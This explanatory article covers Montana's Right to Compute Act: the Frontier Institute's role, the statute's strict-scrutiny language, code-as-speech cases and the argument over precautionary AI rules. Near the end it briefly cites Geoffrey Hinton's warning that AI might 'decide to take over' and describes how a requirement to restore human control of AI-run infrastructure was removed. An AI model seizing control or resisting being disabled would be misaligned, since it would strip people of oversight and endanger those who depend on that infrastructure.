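# The Frontier Institute's Case for a Right to Compute

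## The Frontier Institute and the origins of its proposal

The right to compute is the claim that people have a fundamental right to own and use computing tools, and that government may restrict that right only for strong reasons. Montana was the first American state to write the claim into law. Its Right to Compute Act, Senate Bill 212, protects "computational resources", a term that covers hardware and software, including artificial intelligence tools. Senator Daniel Zolnikov, a Republican from Billings, sponsored the bill. It passed the state Senate by 50 votes to 0 and the House by 61 to 38, according to LegiScan's *MT SB212* (2025), and Governor Greg Gianforte signed it on 16 April 2025. The proposal came from the Frontier Institute, a small free-market think tank in Helena, the state capital.

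The Act matters mainly for its effect in court. American judges review ordinary economic regulations under the rational-basis test, the easiest for the government to pass, which upholds a law if it bears a reasonable relation to a legitimate aim. Appleseed AI's *The Right to Compute*, an essay in favor of the Act, objects that the judge may supply a justification the legislature never offered and had no evidence for. Strict scrutiny, the hardest test to pass, requires the government to show a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored restriction. Suppose a state required a license to run a large AI model at home. A plausible guess that licenses would deter fraud could save the law under rational-basis review, but under strict scrutiny the state would have to show that the danger was grave and that no narrower rule, such as a penalty for the fraud itself, would do. The Act's operative sentence,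 in Montana Code Annotated's *2-10-204. Right to compute* (2025), uses the language of strict scrutiny for restrictions on lawful computing.

### People and money

Kendall Cotton, a Montana native and former policy adviser to the state's insurance commissioner, launched the institute in October 2020 and runs it as chief executive. State Policy Network's *How Montana ignited economic opportunity with Frontier Institute’s ‘Montana Recovery Agenda’* (2021) gives the fullest account of its first months. The network, a national coalition of free-market state think tanks, took Cotton into its start-up program, coached him and helped him with a strategy and a fundraising plan. In June 2021 he was still running the institute alone. The institute is an associate member of the network, according to InfluenceWatch, an online encyclopedia of advocacy groups.

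The institute's early work on taxes, local budgets, health care and schooling had little to do with computers. When it launched, it described its purpose as "breaking down government barriers so that all Montanans can thrive", according to Montana Talks' *Free Market Think Tank Launched in Montana*. The mission statement in Charity Navigator's *Frontier Institute Inc* focuses instead on keeping "today's pioneers" free to build, create and innovate. Pluribus News' *Right to compute bills push back on AI regulation* reported that by early 2025 the institute was campaigning for regulatory reform, cryptocurrency and abundant energy. By then it had a Center for New Frontiers, led by Tanner Avery, who spoke for the institute on the computing bill. Avery was its policy director when the Act became law, according to Western Montana News' *Montana Leads the Nation with Groundbreaking Right to Compute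 Act*.

The institute does not disclose its donors. Tax records show revenue of about $643,000 for 2024, according to Lucido Data's *Frontier Institute Inc*, and spending of $587,690, according to Siviq. Cause IQ lists revenue of $337,791 for an earlier year, so the organization has grown, though it remains small. Cause IQ also names one donor, Atlas Network, which supports free-market think tanks in many countries and made a grant of $55,500. Motorists contribute through a license plate, offered by the Montana Department of Justice, that sends $25 to the institute. None of this shows that a technology company paid for the work on computing, but outsiders cannot rule it out without seeing the donor list.

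Lee Brown, a reader, objected in *Article should have noted Frontier Institute’s agenda* that a Missoula news site had relied on the institute's data without telling readers that the institute belonged to the State Policy Network, which Brown called right-wing.

Zolnikov had a formal tie to the institute some three years before the drafting of the bill began. InfluenceWatch, working from the institute's website in October 2021, listed him on the institute's board of directors with the former Republican congressman Rick Hill and Larry Reed, a former president of the Foundation for Economic Education. The entry described Zolnikov as a former legislator, but by 2023 he was back in office and steering technology bills through the legislature. The listing does not show whether he was still a director in 2024 or 2025, when he was sponsoring the institute's proposal.

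### Research for a part-time legislature

Montana's legislature meets for 90 days every other year. American Thinker's *Montana* (2025) notes that this schedule forces Zolnikov to work quickly. It also leaves members little time to develop their own policy. Cotton thought they had been getting their ideas from left-leaning groups and lobbyists, and he set out to be another source. Before the 2021 session, he published eight proposals. He took them to the new governor's transition team, then to legislative leaders and committee chairs, and met with legislators every week while they worked on the bills. "We really just tried to be their research team on these bills," he told the State Policy Network. The network counts seven of the eight proposals as adopted, including a law on the privacy of digital data.

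The zoning campaign of 2022–23 followed the same method on a larger scale. Cotton and Mark Egge produced the Montana Zoning Atlas, which shows, parcel by parcel, how the state's most sought-after communities treat cheaper kinds of housing. The institute used it to argue that strict local zoning was a root cause of high prices, then sought allies on the left. Cotton explains in State Policy Network's *How Frontier Institute Helped Lower Housing Costs for Montana Residents* that the institute talked to Republicans about free markets and property rights, while its allies talked to the left about climate and social effects. Gianforte formed a housing task force, on which the institute had a voice, and in 2023 the legislature passed zoning reforms.

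Atlas Network's *Blueprint for Success* gives much the same account. Both networks back the institute and have an interest in its victories, so their estimate of how much it contributed may be too high. The coalition was real, though, and Bloomberg, in a passage the State Policy Network quotes, credited this alliance of left and right with clearing a political impasse. The message for Republicans was that owners should be free to use what they own, and it needed little change when the institute turned from land to computers.

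### Older versions of the idea

Others had been making similar arguments for years. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a market-oriented think tank in Washington, says in the institute's *‘Right-to-Compute’ Laws May Be Coming to Your State This Year* that he has advocated "freedom to innovate", and a right to compute in a broad sense, for 34 years. He opposes precautionary regulation, which restricts a technology because lawmakers fear it, before anyone has shown harm. He prefers permissionless innovation, under which people may build and use a new technology until someone shows that it causes harm.

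California's Senate Bill 1047 of 2024 is an example of precautionary regulation. It would have placed safety requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models to prevent disasters, such as mass-casualty events, that no model had yet caused. Barkley and Chinault, who work at the Abundance Institute, a partner of the State Policy Network, object to any such scheme because, they say, it makes people need permission for lawful computing. They concede that the bill's thresholds would have covered only the largest developers, but they worry about the precedent. Thierer told Pluribus News that a right to compute "reverses the burden of proof" and treats innovators as innocent until proven guilty. Eric Gastfriend of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favors public safeguards on AI, told the same outlet that the idea was "deeply out of touch", since polls show broad support for some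 rules.

The proposal drew its general philosophy from Thierer and its legislative precedent from "right to mine" laws for cryptocurrency. These laws protect miners, who run computers that verify transactions in return for new coins, from rules aimed at mining. Zolnikov led one of the first such laws in the country to passage in 2023. Pluribus News traces the right-to-compute movement to these laws and, further back, to campaigns for access to cryptography. The later proposal is far broader because it protects every lawful use of a computer, not only mining. It is also much harder to apply, because the legislature cannot know in advance which activities it is protecting.

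The phrase "right to compute" was in circulation by the autumn of 2023. The campaign website Right to Compute lists an article by John Villasenor in *Scientific American*, dated 23 September 2023, on whether the First Amendment confers such a right, and an essay by Stephen Cobb, "The Right to Compute", dated 16 October. Two weeks after Cobb's essay, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that set reporting requirements based on computing power. The thresholds were 10²⁶ arithmetic operations for training any AI model, 10²³ for training a model mainly on biological sequence data, and 10²⁰ operations per second for a computing cluster. The campaign saw these thresholds as the start of something worse, because officials could lower them without a vote of the legislature.

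Cobb was the lead AI ethicist at Haltia.AI, a Dubai start-up that launched #RightToCompute as a public campaign in January 2024. Tech Buzz Ireland's *Haltia.AI Advocates for #RightToCompute* (2024), which reads much like a company announcement, names Cobb as the main author and the investor Marc Andreessen's techno-optimist manifesto as a partial inspiration. It also states the company's commercial motive, which was to streamline product development while regulation was changing. A second backer, the ASIMOV Protocol, shares a co-founder, Talal Thabet, with Haltia.AI, so the campaign's corporate support was narrower than it appears.

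Cobb had once moved to New Hampshire with the Free State Project, an effort to gather libertarians in one state, and had come to know Keith Ammon, a Republican state representative. Ammon told Pluribus News that Cobb gave him the idea for his proposed right-to-compute amendment to the state constitution. Biden's order also motivated Ammon, who thought it would favor the largest companies over start-ups. He called the amendment a "conversation starter". The campaign site dates the amendment's submission to 19 December 2024.

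None of these accounts says that Cobb also influenced the Frontier Institute. The campaign starts from freedom of thought and cites the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Its site states, "Compute is to thought as the printing press was to speech." The Montana bill instead starts from property and free expression, as the state constitution protects them. This difference is weak evidence for separate origins, since a drafter in Helena would have looked for support in the Montana constitution wherever the idea came from.

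### From report to bill

The institute's own proposal dates from 2024 at the latest. That year the institute published a report on Montana as a site for data centers. According to Ethan Charles Holmes in American Thinker, it called the state a "world-class" destination for computing and presented recognition of a right to compute as a major step toward attracting the industry. The institute was probably using the phrase "right to compute" in 2024, but Holmes paraphrases that passage and was writing in June 2025, after the Act had become law, so his account doesn't quite prove it. He also gives no month for the report, which could have come before or after the first official step toward a bill.

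That step came on 23 September 2024, when the legislature assigned a drafter, according to LegiScan. Biden's order was still in force, and Governor Gavin Newsom of California did not veto SB 1047 until six days later. The Montana draft reached legal review on 13 January 2025, and Zolnikov introduced the finished bill on 24 January, after President Donald Trump had rescinded Biden's order. The two measures that had most alarmed Cobb and Ammon were gone before the bill's first hearing on 30 January.

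Avery gave Pluribus News a different explanation around the time of that hearing, saying the bill was partly a response to the more than 600 AI bills that had appeared in state legislatures the year before. Avery feared that requirements on developers would stifle start-ups and open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Zolnikov said more bluntly that most states were "going in the wrong direction because of fear mongering".

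The institute's part in promoting the idea is clearer than its part in writing the bill. Pluribus News reported that the bill "emerged from" the institute. In a statement of 4 February 2025, summarized on the campaign site, the institute supported SB 212 as a bill that followed its recommendations. Boeh (2025), in *Montana Leads the Way on Digital Liberty. Will South Carolina Follow?*, goes a little further and says that the institute "had a hand in the drafting". Boeh wrote for the Palmetto Promise Institute, a South Carolina think tank that counts the Frontier Institute among its friends. Barkley and Chinault, who credit "Tanner Avery and the team", are also allies. Thierer says that he was not involved in writing the original bill. The sources agree that the institute supplied the policy, but none identifies who wrote particular clauses.

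The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which offers ready-made bills to legislators in many states, soon produced a model bill with nearly identical text, the *Right to Compute Act*. After the New Hampshire House killed Ammon's constitutional amendment, he proposed an ordinary statute in 2026, House Bill 1124, whose test for restrictions on computing matches Montana's. The House approved it unanimously, according to ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* (2026), a letter urging the state Senate to do the same.

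## The argument that computing is property and expression

The Frontier Institute bases the right to compute on rights that Montanans already have. The argument has four steps:

1. A computer is property, and people have a right to acquire, keep and protect what they own.
2. Computing is a means of thinking and speaking, so freedom of expression covers the use of the machine as well as the words that come out of it.
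3. The Montana constitution already protects property and expression. A right to compute applies those old rights to a new tool.
4. A limit on computing should therefore face the same test as a limit on those rights, which is strict scrutiny.

Most of this appears in the findings of the Right to Compute Act, which the institute endorsed before it passed. The best-known version of the second step came after the Act passed, when Tanner Avery called AI and modern computing the "modern printing press" on the podcast American Potential and described the Act as protecting them as forms of free speech. The comparison is therefore part of the institute's defense of the Act and doesn't show how the institute first made the case to legislators.

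The comparison is good in at least one respect, since a government that licensed printing presses could control what people published without censoring a word. Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute makes a similar point about thought in the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* (2025), describing the computer, like the abacus and the slide rule, as an amplifier of human cognition. Barkley also defends the third step, arguing that the Act affirms an existing right, much as the First Amendment protected speech before anyone imagined the internet.

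The fourth step is harder to accept, at least for property. Governments zone land, require building permits and license cars, and courts ordinarily uphold such rules without asking for a compelling interest. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, supports the Act in his Appleseed AI essay, but he expects courts in the other 49 states to uphold AI laws as ordinary economic legislation. If the right already existed in the full sense that Barkley describes, those courts would be applying strict scrutiny now. The argument works better as a proposal that legislatures protect computers more strongly than most other property because so much expression depends on them.

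### The text of the Act

Montana Code Annotated's *Legislative findings -- intent* (2025), section 2-10-202, ties the right to compute to two provisions of Article II of the state constitution, the declaration of rights. Section 3 lists inalienable rights, including the rights to acquire, possess and protect property and the right to a clean and healthful environment. Section 7 forbids laws that impair freedom of speech or expression, but holds people responsible for abusing that freedom. Neither provision mentions computers. The legislature made a large claim in cautious terms, finding that the provisions "embody the notion of a fundamental right" to own and use technological tools.

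Section 2-10-204 of the Montana Code Annotated requires restrictions on the private ownership or lawful use of computational resources to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest".

The scope of that rule depends on the definitions in section 2-10-203 of the Montana Code Annotated, *Definitions* (2025). "Computational resources" are any tools, technologies, systems or infrastructure, digital or analog, that facilitate computation or the storage, transmission or use of information. Examples include hardware, software, algorithms, sensors, networks, cryptography and quantum applications. Read literally, the definition is broad enough to cover a slide rule and probably a filing cabinet. "Government actions" include any law, ordinance, rule, permit or administrative practice that restricts the common or intended use of these resources by their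 owner or by people the owner allows to use them. A "government entity" can be the state, a county, a city, a town or any branch or department of state or local government.

A "compelling government interest" is one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means. Ordinarily a judge weighs the importance of the goal separately from the fit of the restriction. The Montana definition mixes the two, so a goal doesn't even count as compelling if a milder measure would achieve it. The legislature then gave four examples:

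- ensuring that critical infrastructure controlled by AI has a risk management policy;
- addressing conduct that deceives or defrauds the public;
- protecting people, especially minors, from anyone who knowingly distributes deepfakes or other harmful synthetic content;
- preventing or abating common law nuisances, such as unreasonable noise, from data centers.

The list is open-ended, and a court could add to it. Some entries describe measures as much as goals, so a city that acts against a noisy data center could argue that the legislature has already approved its action. The safer reading is that the city has a compelling goal but must still show that its particular rule is necessary and narrow.

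One objection to the list is that it consists of things most voters would like to regulate. Free speech is valuable largely because it protects unpopular speakers, and a right with exceptions for whatever the public dislikes would protect much less. Barkley sees the list as reassurance for people who fear that the Act leaves AI unregulated, since it shows that the state can still pursue fraud and other harmful conduct. How much the Act protects someone with an unpopular use for a computer will depend on how strictly judges apply the tailoring requirement once the government has named a goal from the list.

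### A license for AI chips

Suppose that Montana required a license to own more than 100 AI chips, the specialized processors that developers use to train and run large models. A state office would examine each applicant's purposes and security and could refuse a license. A company in Bozeman rents its 300 chips to university researchers and an animation studio. The office denies it a license, and the company sues.

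The company would almost certainly lose under rational-basis review. The state's lawyers, or the judge, might suggest that large clusters of chips could train dangerous models, or that a license gives officials a useful record of who owns the clusters. The company would lose even if it proved that its customers do harmless work and that the legislature had no particular reason for choosing the number 100, because legislatures are allowed to set imprecise limits.

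Under the Act, the judge would first find that the license is a covered government action, because the definition includes permits. The state might then argue that owning 300 chips without a license is now illegal, so the company has no "lawful purposes" for the Act to protect. That argument would defeat every claim, since any restriction makes something unlawful. A sensible court would ask whether research and animation would be lawful without the license requirement.

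The state's goal of preventing an attack with a weapon designed by AI is surely an interest of the highest order. The state could cite the preamble of the enrolled bill, where legislators noted industry leaders' concern that some uses of powerful computers "may pose a high risk to public health and safety".

The state would have to show that private clusters of just over 100 chips create this danger, that licensing reduces it, and that nothing milder would work, and it would have trouble doing so. The company would answer that counting chips cannot distinguish an animation studio from a weapons laboratory, and that a dangerous customer could rent chips in another state. The legislature could instead have required companies to screen their customers, or imposed security rules only on models that had shown dangerous abilities in tests. A court would probably strike down the licensing requirement.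 A duty to register much larger clusters would be more likely to survive if the state had test results showing what models trained on them could do.

### Whether running a program is speech

A chip license also shows that the expression half of the argument is weakest when applied to hardware. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment does not cover hardware at all. They work at organizations concerned with AI safety and want the government to restrict dangerous models, so they have a reason to read free-speech law narrowly. Their survey of the cases is still useful because it separates the parts of an AI system that the word "computing" groups together.

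The leading early case concerned Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption algorithm called Snuffle as an academic project. Federal rules on arms exports required a license for such software, and Bernstein argued that they stopped him from teaching and publishing his work. A federal district court ruled in 1996 that his software was speech. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit's reasoning favored source code, which programmers read, but did not extend to object code, which instructs a machine. Mark and Scher stress that the decision is not binding precedent and that it depended on Bernstein's use of code to communicate with other researchers.

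Other appeals courts have also considered both what code does and what it communicates. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but that a court should consider the code's functions when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it. The Second Circuit reasoned similarly in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001).

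Mark and Scher conclude from these cases that the First Amendment likely protects the algorithms for training and running AI models, since engineers write, read and discuss them. They think it likely does not protect a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because people don't use them to communicate with each other. Text that a person creates with a model probably counts as that person's speech. On this view, a single act of computing can involve protected algorithms and output as well as unprotected weights and hardware.

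A recent gun case sharpened the line between speech and function. Defense Distributed publishes files that let anyone with a 3D printer make a working plastic pistol. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) recounts that in 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to distribute such files to people without a gun manufacturer's license, and the company sued. Krause (2026), writing for a panel of the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit, upheld the dismissal of the suit. Bearing Arms (2026), a gun-rights site, quotes the central holding that some code qualifies for First Amendment coverage, but "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use does not." According to The Firearm Blog's *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*, a plaintiff must give facts showing that the regulated use of the code communicates ideas.

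Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) judged that the ruling improved software companies' chances of winning protection for code, provided that judges found the code expressive enough. Defense Distributed (2026) has since petitioned the Supreme Court to decide whether communicative code needs any further sign of expressiveness, arguing that the appeals courts now disagree on the point.

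The institute's best reply is that a rule about a tool can restrict speech even though the tool is not speech. In 1983, the US Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on publishers' paper and ink because it singled out the press. A general sales tax on the same goods would have been acceptable. By analogy, a law that kept a newspaper or an animation studio from using AI to make its work would raise a real free-speech problem. A limit on all large clusters would be harder to challenge, because many owners would be using them for purposes other than expression, such as processing payrolls or mining cryptocurrency.

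The institute can also point out that its claim rests on Montana's constitution. The Third Circuit's decision doesn't bind Montana's courts, which may read the state's guarantee of expression more broadly than federal judges read the First Amendment. Even so, the printing-press comparison supports a right to use computers for expression better than it supports a right to use them for everything. For other uses, the Act relies on property rights, and it gives owners far more protection than they usually get.

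It may also protect developers more than federal free-speech law would. Mark and Scher argue that even if the First Amendment covers AI development, courts would probably allow a licensing system with proper procedures. They expect courts to be much stricter about a ban on publishing AI research, requiring proof of a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

### A disputed clause

One clause in the operative sentence could undo much of this protection. The sentence refers to government actions that restrict computing, "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression". The clause may describe every such restriction as an infringement, or it may limit the Act to restrictions that already infringe a constitutional right. Under the second reading, the Bozeman company would have to prove a violation of its property or speech rights before the Act helped it, and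 by then it would hardly need the Act. It might even have to prove both violations, since the text joins the two rights with "and".

The grammar favors the broader reading. A "which" clause set off by commas usually comments on what came before rather than narrowing it. The singular verb "infringes" doesn't agree with the plural "actions", but it makes sense if it refers to the act of restricting. The findings in Montana Code Annotated also support the broader reading, because they apply the same standard to "any restrictions" on private ownership and lawful use, without the "which" clause. The narrow reading would also give the Act almost no effect, and courts try to avoid interpretations that make a law pointless.

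There is also evidence for the narrow reading. In the preamble, legislators complained of far-reaching restrictions on computing, "some of which may infringe" fundamental rights. If only some restrictions infringe, the clause in the operative sentence may be meant to identify those that do. A court might also prefer the operative sentence to the looser language of the preamble. Frazier quotes both passages and treats the Act as covering any state law that affects Montanans' ability to use AI tools. The sponsors probably wanted that reading, and on balance the text supports it, but they could have removed the doubt by deleting eleven words.

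### Whom the Act can bind

Frazier's larger claim is that the Act forces the legislature to do its research before it restricts computing. He has worked alongside the Act's promoters. Frazier and Cotton (2026) discussed on the podcast *Scaling Laws* why other states might copy the Act, and Frazier is a senior fellow at the Abundance Institute, where Barkley works. The Act's definitions do support his reading of the drafters' intent, because they cover "any law" and count the state as a government entity.

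An ordinary statute cannot do that, however. One legislature cannot bind the next, and a statute cannot change what the constitution means. If legislators wanted the chip license, they could write that it applies regardless of the Right to Compute Act. They could also declare in the new law's findings that the license was necessary and narrowly tailored, though a court might examine whether that was true. Because the legislature can set the right aside by majority vote, it is much weaker than freedom of speech.

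Montana's record shows the difference. Roger Mitchell, commenting on the Western Montana News report of the signing, pointed out that the legislature and Gianforte had banned TikTok only two years earlier. A federal judge blocked that ban before it took effect, largely on First Amendment grounds. The legislature could not have overridden the ruling with another state law.

Defenders of the Act can reasonably answer that courts try to read new statutes in harmony with old ones, so they would probably interpret a vague restriction on computing narrowly unless legislators made clear that they meant to override the Act. Doing so openly is politically risky. The Act may also override conflicting state laws enacted before April 2025, since a later statute usually prevails over an earlier one. And a Montana court could someday agree with the legislature's finding that the state constitution protects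 computing. The right would then bind future legislatures, but its authority would come from the court's reading of Article II. Ammon's failed amendment would have written the right directly into New Hampshire's constitution.

No state law can block a valid federal regulation, and the Montana Act includes a section disclaiming any effect on federal law. Barkley nevertheless cites Biden's executive order on AI as a reason to pass right-to-compute laws and calls them a firewall against government control of computing.

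Unlike the legislature, agencies and local governments cannot repeal a state statute. The chair of the Yellowstone County Commission told Vanderby (2026), in *How Montana’s ‘Right to Compute Act’ stymies data center regulation*, that the commissioners don't know what powers they have left. Fairbanks (2026), in *Missoula AI company sues city over data center restrictions*, reports a lawsuit that now invokes the Act against a city ordinance. The Act has no section on remedies, so it does not itself give a successful plaintiff damages or legal fees, but a company may only want a ruling that the restriction is invalid. If Missoula adopted the chip license, the Bozeman company could demand strict scrutiny under the Act the first time it tried to expand there, but if the legislature adopted the license and exempted it from the Act, the company would have to rely on the constitution alone.

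## The argument against precautionary AI regulation

The Frontier Institute had two arguments for leaving AI largely unregulated. In 2024 it argued that Montana could attract an industry by recognizing a right to compute. By early 2025, with the bill before the legislature, it was also warning that rules made before anyone had shown harm would hold back start-ups and open-source models. Its allies, especially Adam Thierer, supplied most of the reasoning for that warning.

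### What Montana stood to gain

The economic argument comes from the institute's 2024 report on data centers, which Ethan Charles Holmes described in American Thinker in June 2025. Holmes says the institute praised Montana's cool, dry climate, low risk of natural disaster and existing fiber-optic cable. These advantages lower an operator's costs. Servers turn almost all their electricity into heat, which is cheaper to remove where the outside air is cool, and a disaster can cut off every customer at once. Holmes also mentions abundant land, nearby energy and business-friendly policies, though these may be his own additions.

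The institute's claim that recognizing the right would help attract data centers is weaker. Montana already had the climate and the cable, and companies were interested before the law changed. In December 2024, a month before Zolnikov introduced the bill, the utility NorthWestern Energy announced plans to supply up to 400 megawatts to two data centers, according to *Data Center Watchdog Signup*, a campaign page from the Montana Environmental Information Center, an advocacy group.

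A right to compute could still reassure a company that expects to run a data center for decades and fears that a county will later restrict it. It would offer much less protection from AI safety rules elsewhere, because California can regulate a model offered to Californians no matter where the company keeps its servers. The economic argument is mainly about permits and zoning and has little bearing on whether rules for AI models are wise.

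### Fear of the unknown

Zolnikov, who sponsored the institute's proposal, made the public case against such rules most often. Pluribus News' *Montana emerges as tech policy leader*, published after Governor Greg Gianforte signed the bill, reported that he also serves on the institute's board.

He told a reporter that the right to compute was "basically the right to use technology" and listed vehicles and the printing press among earlier tools (Murphy, 2025). In committee, he complained that Americans had once found innovation exciting and now feared what they didn't understand (Sagner, 2025, *Montana Lawmakers Move to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*). He said he wanted to "open the door" and then restrict AI narrowly, unlike states that were "basically trying to ban everything" (Daily Montanan, *Lawmakers look to build artificial intelligence framework for Montana*).

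Few states were regulating AI in this way. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted 450 AI bills in 2024, well below the 600 that the institute's Tanner Avery cited. Murphy reports that the conference sorted them into three main types: government use of AI, deepfakes and consumer protection. Montana legislators introduced 48 AI-related bills in 2025, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025). Zolnikov co-sponsored some of them, including one on health insurers' use of AI. He accepted rules against particular abuses but objected to rules on the technology itself.

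Thierer gave his reasons for that position in the Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022). He argues that designers cannot foresee most of the ways a complex system will fail, so they learn by putting it to use and correcting it. A rule that forbids use until the designer has proved the system safe prevents this learning along with the harm, and it still misses the harms that nobody thought of. The loss is hard to see because it consists of products that nobody built.

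Suppose a hospital in eastern Montana tries using AI to schedule appointments. After a month, the staff notice that it gives early morning slots to patients who live three hours away. A laboratory test would probably have missed the problem, and the hospital can fix it in an afternoon. Thierer's argument is persuasive here because the mistake is small, visible and easy to undo.

### Who has to prove what

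Thierer says in Pluribus News that a right to compute reverses the burden of proof and makes innovators innocent until proven guilty. This is partly right, because strict scrutiny makes the government justify its rule in court, which MultiState notes is rarely easy.

The comparison with a criminal trial is misleading. Courts presume that defendants are innocent because punishing someone for a crime they didn't commit is a grave wrong, but a safety rule punishes nobody who follows it. Federal law requires a drug company to show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it, and few people would call that a presumption of guilt. The Montana Act also doesn't go as far as the slogan. It requires the government to show that a restriction is necessary, but not to wait until someone is harmed. Test results showing that a model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus might be enough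 to justify a restriction.

### California's bill and its successor

California's SB 1047 is a 2024 example of advance AI regulation. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It also covered modified versions if the extra training used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Before training began, the developer had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage. Outside auditors would check compliance every year, and the state's attorney general could sue.

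The bill created no licensing office, so the complaint that people would need permission to compute only loosely applies to it. A developer would have judged its own risks first and answered for that judgment later. But the duties would have applied before any harm occurred, and a developer that misjudged what counted as "unreasonable" could have faced a lawsuit.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 because he thought a model's size and cost were poor measures of its danger, since a small, specialized model might be just as harmful as a large one. In his veto message, he agreed with the bill's author that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, so he was not objecting to precaution itself.

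A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53. It kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and placed its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law also requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state and protects employees who raise concerns. SB 53 dropped the shutdown requirement and the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. In slides for Montana lawmakers that November, the Abundance Institute (2025) still listed it among the state policies "not to follow". Opposing SB 53 is harder to defend than opposing SB 1047, because a company can comply with SB 53 and still build and release whatever model it likes.

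### Why some rules cannot wait

Thierer's argument assumes that people can recover from mistakes and correct them, but some mistakes with AI would not allow that. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them. If users then discover that the model gives good instructions for making a pathogen, the developer can improve the next version, but neither the developer nor a court can withdraw the copies already on thousands of private machines. This is a particular problem for the institute because open-source models are among the things Avery most wanted to protect.

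Evidence may also arrive too late, because the most convincing proof that a restriction is necessary would be the kind of disaster it was supposed to prevent. Montana's legislative calendar makes this problem worse. If a danger came to light in June 2027, after that year's session, the legislature would not ordinarily meet again until January 2029. Zolnikov draws a different lesson from the calendar, telling Murphy that legislators have "one shot to do it and do it right". A bad rule would also stay in place for two years, though legislators could write it to expire.

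The burden of proof also falls on the state, which knows less about a model than its developer does. Developers run the tests and see the failures first, while a legislator in Helena sees what the companies choose to publish. If a state must prove that a model is dangerous before restricting it, the state needs some way to find out, which is a good reason for disclosure laws such as SB 53.

Some of the people who developed the technology share these fears. Pittman (2026) told a Montana state task force about several of them, including Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to warn that AI might "decide to take over", and Yoshua Bengio, who called for a pause in development. Both men supported SB 1047. Pittman's slides also cite a 2023 statement, with more than 350 signatories, that called for making the risk of human extinction from AI a global priority. The preamble to the Right to Compute Act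 itself acknowledges such worries, in a passage that was in the bill from the start and remained through every amendment.

Expert warnings make a danger plausible, but they do not show that a particular rule would reduce it. Some people who issue warnings also have interests of their own. Pittman lists Sam Altman for asking Congress to regulate AI, but Altman runs OpenAI, which could afford compliance costs that might ruin a start-up.

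Zolnikov himself has legislated against harm before it happened. In the same session, he sponsored a bill to protect neural data, the electronic records of a person's brain activity, because he expected advertisers to want them once the devices improved. He told colleagues they should draw some lines "before we get there". He told Pluribus News that if the technology took 20 years to arrive, Montana would be 20 years ahead.

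Zolnikov reconciles the two bills through property rights. He told Holmes that people own their data and that companies may innovate freely "as long as you're not crossing my property lines". The principle is coherent, and the neural data bill requires companies to get consent without limiting what they may build. But someone killed in an attack that an AI model made possible never consented to the risk either. By this principle, a serious danger to bystanders is a better reason for early rules than advertisers' interest in brain scans.

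### The reply from existing law

Supporters of the Act answer that the state can already punish people who misuse AI. In the James Madison Institute's journal, Barkley points to the laws against fraud and harassment. Thierer adds product recalls, consumer protection law and negligence lawsuits. Existing law works well for familiar wrongs. A man who clones a grandmother's voice to steal her savings has committed fraud, and prosecutors can charge him without a new law about voice models.

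Delaying AI tools also harms people. The Center for Data Innovation's *How some states are resisting unnecessary AI regulations* (2025) warns that broad rules would raise costs, slow progress and widen the gap between people with and without advanced AI tools. In *Protecting our right to compute*, a March 2025 op-ed in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald, Barkley had made a similar complaint about strict pre-deployment rules. The Abundance Institute told Montana lawmakers that AI could improve health care in rural communities. If it does, a rule that delays a good diagnostic tool for three years will harm patients who never learn that the tool could have helped them.

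Existing law is much weaker against a catastrophe, because a lawsuit would come after people had died. The threat of a lawsuit also gives a start-up with $5 million in assets too little reason to be careful, since it could not pay $500 million in damages.

Thierer largely concedes this point. His 2022 essay accepts the strictest precautionary controls for harms that are, among other things, highly probable, irreversible or catastrophic, and gives autonomous weapons as an example, but he thought the vast majority of AI technologies posed no such harms. SB 1047's supporters could have agreed with him about that majority, since their bill covered only models that were extremely expensive to train. They disagreed with him about whether those few models were dangerous enough to justify precaution, and about how much evidence a state needs before it acts. Thierer wants critics to prove the risk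 with a proper cost-benefit analysis. He wrote six months before ChatGPT's release, and his general argument doesn't establish how dangerous later models are.

### How the shutdown requirement disappeared

As introduced, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) itself included a precaution for critical infrastructure controlled by an AI system. It required the deployer, meaning the person or organization using the system, to be able to disable the system's control and return the facility to human control within a reasonable time. The deployer also had to keep a plan for running the facility without AI, and review and test it every year. Part of this looks borrowed from SB 1047, which also required a shutdown capability and required developers to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure.

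LegiScan records a hearing before the Senate Energy, Technology and Federal Relations Committee on 30 January 2025 but lists no witnesses. On 25 February the committee amended the bill and approved it 13 to 0. Zolnikov requested the amendment that removed the shutdown requirement, according to the Montana Legislature's copy of it.

The provision that replaced it, Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), requires deployers to develop a reasonable risk management policy "after deploying the system". The policy must consider a recognized framework, such as that of the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. The section sets no deadline, requires no tests and provides no penalty.

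| | Introduced bill | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Any AI system controlling critical infrastructure | Only "critical" AI systems |
| Human control | Deployer must be able to restore it | No requirement |
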